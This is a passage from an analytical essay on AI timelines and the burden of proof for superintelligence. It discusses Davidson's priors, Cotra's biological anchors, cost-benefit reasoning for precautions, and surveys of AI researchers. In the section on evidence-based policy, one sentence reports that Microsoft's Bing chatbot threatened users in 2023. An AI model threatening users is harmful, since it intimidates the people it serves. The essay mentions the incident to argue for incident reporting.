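Davidson's preferred first-year chance is 1 in 300, so the result is 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%. The decades of failure lower it only slightly, since a sixteen-year effort would have had a 5.1% chance without them. Someone who starts at 1 in 300 expects to wait about three centuries for even odds, so 64 years without success isn't very surprising. Past failure is therefore a weak argument against AGI soon. To arrive at a much lower probability, someone would need to have thought, before anyone started, that AGI would take many centuries.

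The 1 in 300 figure comes from comparing AGI with several classes of past achievement. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each class.

| What AGI is compared with | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build: optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| The same: conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| The same: lower bound | 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |
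| Transformative technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% |

Davidson thinks the first class is the most informative. He lists 11 scientific and technical efforts that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and tries to adjust for having picked successes. His best data are on mathematical conjectures, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He considers all of these arguments fairly weak.

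Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort. If a trial is instead a 1% increase in the total work AI researchers have done so far, Davidson's estimate for 2036 rises to 8%, because AI research has been growing faster than research in general. If a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, the estimate rises to about 15%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate work since then, would cut the 4.2% to 0.2%. But very little technical progress happened in most of those years, and when Davidson weights each year by its progress, the figure rises back to about 3%.

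Davidson averages over these choices, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and estimates an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimates are 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

He also tried dividing AGI into separate achievements that all have to happen, as sceptics do when they multiply conditions. With 100 independent achievements, the 4.2% rises to 6.9%. This is partly because he holds the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, so adding requirements moves probability from the early decades to later ones. He also makes no assumption about how many of the achievements are still missing. A sceptic who thinks most of them are missing can get a much lower number, but has to argue separately that they are missing.

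Davidson's priors make the burden of proof much lighter. Moving from his 13% by 2060 to Karnofsky's 50% requires evidence about AI itself with a likelihood ratio of about 7, and moving from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 requires a ratio of 8. That is a substantial requirement, but a few good pieces of independent evidence could meet it.

### Economic growth

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and Karnofsky thinks transformative AI could raise that to 100% a year or more. Growth in the richest countries was stagnating when he wrote, and he thought this was a reasonable ground for doubting forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

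For forecasts over several decades, Karnofsky gives more weight to the longer record, in which economic growth mostly sped up. Roodman's model projects explosive growth some time between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky uses this only to argue that such growth wouldn't be bizarre. Davidson's report on whether AI could push growth above 30% a year also found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

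One reader of the essays objected that the recent slowdown is worse than it looks. Through most of history, growth had sped up by the time the economy had doubled three times. The economy has doubled three times since 1965, but growth has fallen from about 6% a year to about 3%. Karnofsky agreed that this matters and said that, based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%. Raising that probability to two-thirds would take evidence about AI with a likelihood ratio of roughly 20 to 40, several times what Davidson's prior requires. The comparison is loose, since AI could transform the world without growth exploding, but it shows that Karnofsky's different angles on the question imply different requirements for how strong the evidence must be.

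### Biological anchors

Karnofsky needed evidence about AI to meet whatever burden remained, and he didn't think anyone could simply extrapolate how capable AI systems were. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he points out that experts can't agree on how to measure capability and that he has no track record of forecasts like this one. He looked instead for an underlying quantity that changes steadily, like the temperature of water being heated. Water at 150°F shows no bubbles, but someone watching a thermometer can still predict when it will boil.

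The quantity Karnofsky chose was the computing power that AI developers can afford. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra drafted a report, usually called "Bio Anchors", which treats computing power as what Epoch AI calls a "key bottleneck" to progress. Karnofsky explains the report's method in a later essay in his *Forecasting transformative AI* series. The method starts from an estimate of the size of the human brain and assumes that a transformative model would have to be about ten times as large. It then estimates the cost of training such a model by trial and error. This cost depends heavily on the task, because a million attempts at a month-long task cost far more than a million attempts at a one-second task. For the longest tasks, training would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world.

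Cotra then projected that computing would get cheaper and developers' budgets would grow, perhaps to a trillion dollars or more. The forecast date is when the budget covers the cost. Even with a trillion dollars to spend on the longest tasks, the cost would have to fall by a factor of a million.

The anchors are many orders of magnitude apart. In Davidson's version, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and 30 years last about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. Repeating all of animal evolution would take about 10⁴¹. GPT-3, the largest training run at the time, used about 3 × 10²³, which is close to the first anchor but more than 17 orders of magnitude below the second. Cotra spread her probability over several approaches and got a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's estimates were similar but lower for the end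 of the century.

Critics objected that nobody would build transformative AI through one gigantic training run. Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees, and expects AI to spread through the economy and improve by many routes. He also accepts that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle, since good training data may be very hard to get for some tasks. Cotra's model leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, whereas a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature.

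He defends it as a way to decide which opinions are reasonable. He argues that by 2060 developers should be able to afford even extravagantly large training runs, and they will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He can therefore sympathise with probabilities between 25% and 75% for that date, but not with any outside that range. His range is 10% to 50% for 2036 and about a third to 90% for 2100.

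His estimate for 2060 also shows how heavy he thinks the burden of proof is. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then, which on most subjects he would translate into a probability of 60–65%. He lowers it to 50% here because he considers the burden "significant though not overwhelming". This reduces the odds by less than a factor of two.

"Bounding" seems too strong for this. The calculation estimates when a certain amount of computing power will become affordable. It can't be used to estimate how long the remaining problems will take to solve, or to rule out a discovery that makes most of that computing power unnecessary. Karnofsky relies on his own judgement for both, so the ranges are mostly his view of what can happen in 40 years. But the calculation does weaken one reason for doubt, that developers will never be able to afford enough computing power.

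### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that people use to estimate how likely a new one is. AGI belongs to many reference classes. It is an ambitious technology that a serious scientific field wants to build, and such fields often succeed. It would also be an upheaval on the scale of farming or industry, and such upheavals are very rare. Predictions of AGI resemble those of religious groups who expected an unseen force to sweep society away. Probability theory has no rule for choosing among these classes, so people can pick one that gives the answer they already favour.

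In response to the unflattering comparisons, Karnofsky agrees that most people who say their cause is enormously important must be wrong, and suggests checking whether this claim has better arguments or more trustworthy people behind it than the others. This is sensible, but it assesses the evidence directly and gives up on using the class of such claims to set the burden of proof.

Davidson responds by using several classes at once and showing how much the result depends on them. One objection to his method is that it should work equally well for mind reading or a cure for ageing. If it gives every such technology a decent chance, it will predict many revolutions that never happen. Davidson uses this objection to check his estimates. He supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that an average of fewer than 0.5 of them will arrive in a decade.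 From this he derives the upper limit of 1 in 100 in the table.

Even so, the first-year chances in the table range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50. To reach even odds, evidence for AGI by 2036 needs a likelihood ratio of about 190 at the bottom of that range and about 7 at the top. Davidson suggests narrowing the gap by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well his method would have predicted them, but he left that for future research.

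### What counts as transformative

A common definition of transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A reader of Karnofsky's series pointed out that the world economy roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. By that measure, the software of the computer age may already qualify. A stricter definition requires software to make economic growth ten times faster, but excludes AI that takes control of the world while growth stays normal. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about "transformative AI" and "AGI", and suggests that forecasters might do better to ask about specific capabilities or effects.

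Karnofsky conceded that the term was too vague to give to superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy, but said he had found no better way to refer to something important. That is a fair defence of using the term in conversation, but a weaker defence of using it in a forecast of 50% by 2060, because people in 2060 could disagree about whether the predicted event had happened.

The vagueness matters even more for superintelligence. Davidson admits that his method barely responds to small changes in the definition of AGI, because the same rough comparisons would apply to a slightly easier or harder goal. A prior this coarse can show that AGI within decades isn't outlandish, but it is much less informative about how far AI will go afterwards, which is the part of the claim Thorstad calls extraordinary.

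### Who checked the reports

Karnofsky's case rests on a handful of long technical reports, many of which came from Open Philanthropy while he was its co-chief executive. He writes in *AI Timelines* that outside experts reviewed most of them. Machine learning researchers read Cotra's, economists read the one on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty read Davidson's. Roodman's had no review of its own. Some reviewers disagreed strongly with parts of the reports, but Karnofsky didn't think any report contradicted a clear consensus.

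No established field studies when transformative AI will arrive, so there was no consensus to contradict. The question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history, and each reviewer could check only a part. Karnofsky doesn't think AI researchers can fill the gap by themselves. He compares relying on them to asking solar power or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also agrees with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He disagrees only with those who would wait for a mature field before taking the idea seriously.

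One of Karnofsky's reasons is that ideas without a consensus behind them need attention before anyone can refute them. He and his colleagues had spent years looking for a fatal flaw without finding one, and he hoped that publishing would attract better critics. He himself raises the possibility that the people best able to find a flaw thought the subject too silly to bother with. If so, the search would probably have failed even if there was a flaw, so its failure is weak evidence that there isn't one.

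### The forecasts since 2021

Nobody can score Karnofsky's forecasts yet, since the earliest is for 2036, but many forecasters have since made much more aggressive ones. In November 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo told him that he would be mildly surprised if AI hadn't brought the world to a point of no return by 2036. Kokotajlo argued that there were several plausible routes to that point, and that all of them would have to fail for the world not to reach it. Karnofsky answered that people could have listed several routes in 1970 or 1990 too. He accepted that models were now much closer to the size of a human brain, but he wouldn't go above 50%, because GPT-3 had been out for more than a year and seemingly nobody had got it to do anything much like a person's economically useful work.

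That last observation is badly out of date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that by 2026 AI could often complete very large software engineering jobs if the results were easy to check. It puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Even Ege Erdil, who doubts that a software feedback loop will run very far, has a median of 2040 for full automation, 20 years before Karnofsky's 50% date.

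Davidson's prior, by contrast, has fallen. In 2021 he calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%, largely because five of the sixteen years would have passed. By his definition, 2025 did end without AGI. The person in isolation knows only about the additional effort and failure, not what the systems can now do. Moving from 4.6% to even odds on AGI by 2036 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 21, so anyone who uses this prior and thinks AGI is likely by then has to show that the progress since 2020 is evidence that strong.

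## The view that preparation does not need proof

Some writers think society can make many of its decisions without settling how much evidence people need before they believe that superintelligence is likely. In their view, the amount of evidence needed depends on the decision, and funding a research programme takes much less than banning a technology.

This view can justify acting on a possibility that nobody can rule out, but it doesn't make superintelligence any more probable. Anyone who calls superintelligence likely still has to provide evidence.

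### A 1% chance

The philosopher Chappell (2026) gives a deliberately minimal version of this view in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. Chappell argues that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, so people will build it sooner or later. Given reasonable uncertainty, the chance that they do so within five years is at least 1%. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. Society shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of that kind, so AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions. Chappell doesn't specify which precautions, because the argument is for people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

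In the discussion below the post, a critic who writes as fergusq rejects the 1% figure. Superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so fergusq argues that the chance for any single decade is far below 1%. Even a claim of 1% therefore needs evidence, and fergusq sees almost none. Progress in current language models doesn't count as progress towards superintelligence, in fergusq's view, because the models can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. This critic applies default scepticism even to a very small probability, writing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim.

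Even on those terms, the burden of proof is fairly light. If the prior probability of superintelligence in a given decade is 1 in 1,000, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 raises it to 1%. A prior of 1 in 10,000 would require a ratio of about 100.

Chappell replies that superintelligence is more likely in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress in AI than in other decades. Fergusq answers with the example of Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. The first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell then imagines a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He thinks it would be incredible if the present weren't on it. His reasoning seems to be that one of those periods leads to superintelligence,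 so each has a chance of very roughly 1 in 100. Chappell argues that Lovelace's contemporaries could have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still have had a credible chance of rapid progress.

That is correct, but it shows why such claims are hard to test. Another participant, Yarrow Bouchard, points out that after a decade without superintelligence, someone who had given it a 2% chance and someone who had given it a 0.002% chance could both still say their estimate was right. The likelihood ratio between the two forecasts would be about 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way.

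David Mathers, who agrees with Chappell on the 1%, argues that a probability far below it requires too much confidence. Someone who is 95% sure that current methods are a dead end, and who gives superintelligence a 20% chance this decade if they aren't, already gives it a 1% chance overall. Informed people disagree about whether current methods are a dead end, so it is hard to justify being much more than 95% sure. I find no equally good argument for raising the figure to 20%, for example, without looking at the evidence about AI itself.

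Fergusq also argues that a 1% chance wouldn't justify much work on AI safety, because companies, universities and some governments already fund it and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. Those objections concern what the precautions would achieve, which matters as much as the probability.

### When a measure pays for itself

Suppose a disaster would cost 500 units, and a measure costing 1 unit would cut that loss by a tenth. The measure is worth taking if:

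probability of the disaster × share of the loss avoided × loss > cost

A tenth of 500 is 50, so the measure is worth its cost whenever the probability is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the cost, and how strong the evidence must be for someone who starts at 1% to reach it.

| Cost of cutting the loss by a tenth | Pays above | Likelihood ratio needed from 1% |
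|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | None |
| 1 | 2% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 25 |
| 40 | 80% | 400 |

Someone who thinks disaster very unlikely can therefore support the cheapest measure without any new evidence, while the most expensive one requires near-proof that disaster will happen. An expensive measure may achieve more, however. One that costs 100 units but halves the loss is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above 40%.

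This formula uses the probability of the disaster, which is lower than the probability of superintelligence. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of then causing the disaster, the probability of the disaster is 0.1%, far too low for even the 1-unit measure to break even. The result depends just as much on how well the measure works. If it cuts the loss by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the break-even probability rises from 2% to 20%. Fergusq's doubts about safety research could therefore be reason enough to reject a proposal even if Chappell is right about the 1%.

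### The evidence dilemma

Officials can also wait for better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if officials wait, AI may improve so suddenly that they can no longer reduce the risk. In the next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that early action can entrench measures that don't work. Both editions cover many risks besides superintelligence, and the 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations.

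In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the term more one-sidedly, treating the dilemma as a trap for people who insist on certainty. They compare waiting to buying home insurance once smoke is creeping under the kitchen door. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but argue that much of the preparation is worthwhile anyway because it costs little if it proves unnecessary. One example is an "if-then commitment", a promise to adopt a safeguard if a test reveals a particular dangerous ability. Until then, the main expense is designing and running the tests. Some of their other proposals would cost far more, such as spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

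Waiting can be better than acting now, even when acting now is worthwhile. Suppose a measure costs 10 units, which can't be recovered, and would save 50 in a disaster that has a 30% chance of happening. Acting now has an expected gain of 0.3 × 50 − 10, or 5 units. But suppose a year of research will show that the true probability is either 60% or zero, and each answer is equally likely. Officials who wait will spend the money only if the answer is 60%, so their expected gain is half of (0.6 × 50 − 10), or 10 units, which is twice the gain from acting now.

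But if a year's delay halves what the measure can save, the gain from waiting drops to 2.5 units, and officials should act now. Waiting also loses its advantage if they can cancel the measure later and recover the money. Irreversible measures therefore need stronger evidence than reversible ones that cost the same, unless delay would do a lot of damage.

### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to use forecasts of AGI as scenarios to plan for, instead of choosing the best estimate of its arrival date and planning around that. Defence planners already prepare this way for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11, even if they consider such events unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious.

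Some policies are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. In either case, governments will need staff who understand the technology and can test it. Other policies depend on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements make most sense if AI will advance quickly, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes most sense if it won't. For these policies, the RAND researchers want governments to specify in advance which developments would make them reconsider. The two they suggest are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

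The first of these may already have happened. Redwood Research's finding that AI can often complete very large software jobs comes close, although it applies to jobs whose results are easy to check. An agency that has planned only for a late arrival should at least be reviewing its plans.

Sarma and colleagues don't want such triggers to set off policies automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People also disagree about what a milestone means when AI reaches it. This is a problem for if-then commitments, which are only useful if people keep them.

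The right moment to respond also varies. Security measures have to be decided before a model's release, based on what it can do in tests. Help for workers can wait until people lose jobs, but governments need years to build the programs that provide it. If the forecasts with the shortest timelines are right, many of these preparations won't be ready in time.

Scenario planning reduces the need for precise probabilities but doesn't remove it. Planners still have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, because a government that prepared for every imaginable disaster would run out of money.

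### Numbers nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think the probabilities in these arguments are too poor to use. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) concerns forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from thousands of earlier crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a good set of past cases nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

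They cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If these were the probabilities of the disaster in the table, the experts would buy the measure costing 1 unit and the superforecasters wouldn't. But both groups would buy the measure costing 0.1 units and reject the one costing 10. Unreliable probabilities are therefore a serious problem only for measures whose break-even point falls within the range of disagreement.

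A good track record can't settle who is right about very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone with an excellent record could therefore be overestimating a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. This matters much less for a forecaster who gives superintelligence a 30% chance by some date, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the milestones are clear.

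Very large losses make the problem worse. If the loss in the example is 500 million units instead of 500, the 1-unit measure is worth taking whenever the risk is above 2 in 100 million, and nobody can tell whether a risk is above or below that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The RAND researchers warn that people can use catastrophic risks to defend almost any level of precautionary spending. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies. A ban on advanced AI might have a tiny chance of preventing extinction and a tiny chance of causing it, perhaps by delaying a defence against some other threat. When both chances are guesses, multiplying them by an enormous loss doesn't show which policy is safer.

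Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes people an explanation they could reasonably accept when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. They therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research budget, and it would hold even if the forecasts were much better.

In reply, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who reject numerical forecasts still rely on unstated estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. One of their own readers similarly argues that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*,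 the blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the cruder mistake of reasoning that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that mistake, since they want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one. Hickman is right that their opposition to restrictions needs its own support. But writing a guess as a percentage makes it clearer without giving it more support, and for risks as unusual as extinction, Hickman's argument mostly shows that percentages add clarity.

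### Rules that produce evidence

Even preparation that costs little money takes time and attention. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) worried that speculation about superintelligence would distract governments from harms that AI was already causing. His example was the voluntary commitments the White House had negotiated with AI companies, which applied only to future models more powerful than any then available and largely failed to address the problems of products the companies were already selling. He also warned that fear of superintelligence could make expensive policies, such as requiring a licence to train advanced models, look more attractive than they were. His doubts about the technology have held up poorly, but his concern about distraction still applies because officials have limited time.

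Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see more danger in demanding too much evidence than in demanding too little. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. And industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

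The tobacco comparison is limited because researchers already had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking causes cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence is coming. AI companies can also benefit from exaggerating its prospects. O'Shaughnessy describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, avoiding hard questions in Congress about existing products by talking about hypothetical future ones.

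Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. The paper accepts that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but considers it a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because such rules produce the missing evidence. It proposes 15 measures, including registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) responds to the evidence dilemma similarly, with public transparency, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents.

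These rules don't depend on a particular forecast, and they would help to test several. Without them, a company has a reason not to write down the dangers it finds, since the documents could be used against it in court. Critics object that paperwork is a burden and that reporting rules could lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules will follow only if the new information persuades people. Their answer is reasonable if governments are as willing to relax rules when the evidence is reassuring as they are to tighten them when it isn't.

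## What surveys of AI researchers can show

People who want to know when superintelligence might arrive often ask AI researchers, as Bostrom did for his 2014 book. A survey can show fairly directly what researchers expect. Using it as evidence about AI itself also requires assuming that the people who replied resemble those who didn't, and that AI researchers can foresee the progress of their own field.

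### The main surveys

Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran one of the early surveys in 2012 and 2013, and Sarma and colleagues still count it among the major ones. They wrote to 549 people: participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They got 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The largest group of replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI and presumably took the idea more seriously than most of their colleagues.

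Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led a much larger series. Her team writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than choosing experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round, held in October 2023, in detail. The team looked for the email address of everyone who had published at any of six venues in 2022, offered each person $50, and got 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses. A fourth round followed in 2024.

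The survey had two versions of its question about human-level AI. Some respondents answered about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered about "full automation of labour" (FAOL), which is reached once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both versions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

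| Round | Venues | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The extra venues don't explain the jump, because respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else.

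The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption.

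It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the 80%. Multiplying by it gives the experts roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability passes 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.)

The panellists were also forecasting when the panel itself would decide that AGI had arrived. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. A footnote in the institute's summary defines the milestone differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the top performers is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so anyone who quotes the 2050 figure should say which definition they mean.

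AGI by the panel's main definition looks easier than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and allows higher costs. Yet the panel's date for AGI is three years later than the AI Impacts respondents' date for HLMI, even though the panel answered two and a half years after they did. This doesn't show that experts have become more sceptical, because the respondents and the wording both changed. The panel's ratings also rose on a question it answered twice, about the likely impact of AI by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

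The choice of respondents can matter more than any of this. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecaster in a survey open to anyone expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. People who volunteer to forecast AI progress are not a random sample of any population, and the group that invited them is well known for forecasting early dates.

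### Every task or every occupation

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) is hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Respondents were assigned the questions at random, so differences between the people asked shouldn't explain the gap. The gap was also more than sixty years in both earlier rounds of the survey.

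Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the gap between the two dates the weirdest part of the survey. If both dates were right, AI would be able to do everything better than people, including AI research, two human generations before it could do every job. He suspects that respondents just assumed life would stay normal and develop at a normal pace.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason either, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only the people who answered about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people who answered about FAOL had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first probably leads people to give a later date. Some respondents may also have pictured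 physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to consider adoption.

The researchers could test the second explanation by asking the HLMI question after the same warm-up and seeing how much the gap shrinks. In the warm-up, respondents named "computer and mathematical" work more often than any other kind as among the last to be automatable, perhaps because they knew best what was hard about their own jobs.

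Until someone explains the gap between 2047 and 2116, people can accurately quote the same survey for whichever of the two dates they prefer. The gap is larger than any change in either date from one round of the survey to the next.

### From many answers to one date

The figure of 2047 comes from a calculation with several steps, not from a typical respondent's answer, and it depends on how the researchers carry out each step.

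Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, while the other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent person's answers to the two questions would match. But the first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34, so the wording alone moved the date from about 2040 to about 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

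That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift that drew attention. The shift still looks real, because the 2022 figure of 37 years also combined both wordings, and even the later of the two 2023 figures (34 years) is below it. So the surveys are better evidence that AI researchers' expectations changed than of what those expectations were.

The researchers then turn each person's three points into a complete curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly. It also approaches 100% eventually, so the results can't reflect the opinion of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist.

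In the last step, the researchers average the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. This mean reaches 50% in 2047. A mean and a median can differ widely when opinion is split. If three out of five people give a 90% chance for some year and the other two give zero, the mean is 54% but the median is 90%. If one of the three switches to zero, the mean falls to 36% and the median falls to zero. A minority who expect very late dates can also keep the mean below 50% for a long time. If 30% of respondents give practically no chance of full automation by a given year, the rest have to average 71% before the mean reaches 50%.

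Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examines the judgements involved in fitting and averaging, and suggests reporting a range instead of one median year. With the questions about tasks and occupations combined, the range runs from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. That seems a much better summary, because it doesn't suggest that the field has settled on the late 2040s and it gives people less opportunity to pick whichever of the two questions suits them.

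Some of the answers also fit together badly. The respondents' combined forecast was 24 years for HLMI, but 27 years for solving long-standing problems in mathematics such as the Millennium Prize problems. So machines would do every task better than people three years before they could do this one. That isn't quite a contradiction, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve the hardest problems. But it does suggest that people were giving rough impressions, not working from a shared picture of how AI would develop. (AI took three years to solve one of those problems, not 27.)

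### After human-level AI

A date for HLMI is not a date for superintelligence. Machines could do every task a little better than people without greatly exceeding them.

The AI Impacts surveys did ask what would happen after HLMI. The table shows the median answers.

| Supposing that HLMI exists | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
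| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

AI that is "vastly better than humans" is the closest these surveys come to superintelligence. The typical respondent thought it would probably follow HLMI, but over decades. Müller and Bostrom had asked nearly the same question about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Their respondents' median answers were also 10% for within two years of HLMI, but 75% for within thirty.

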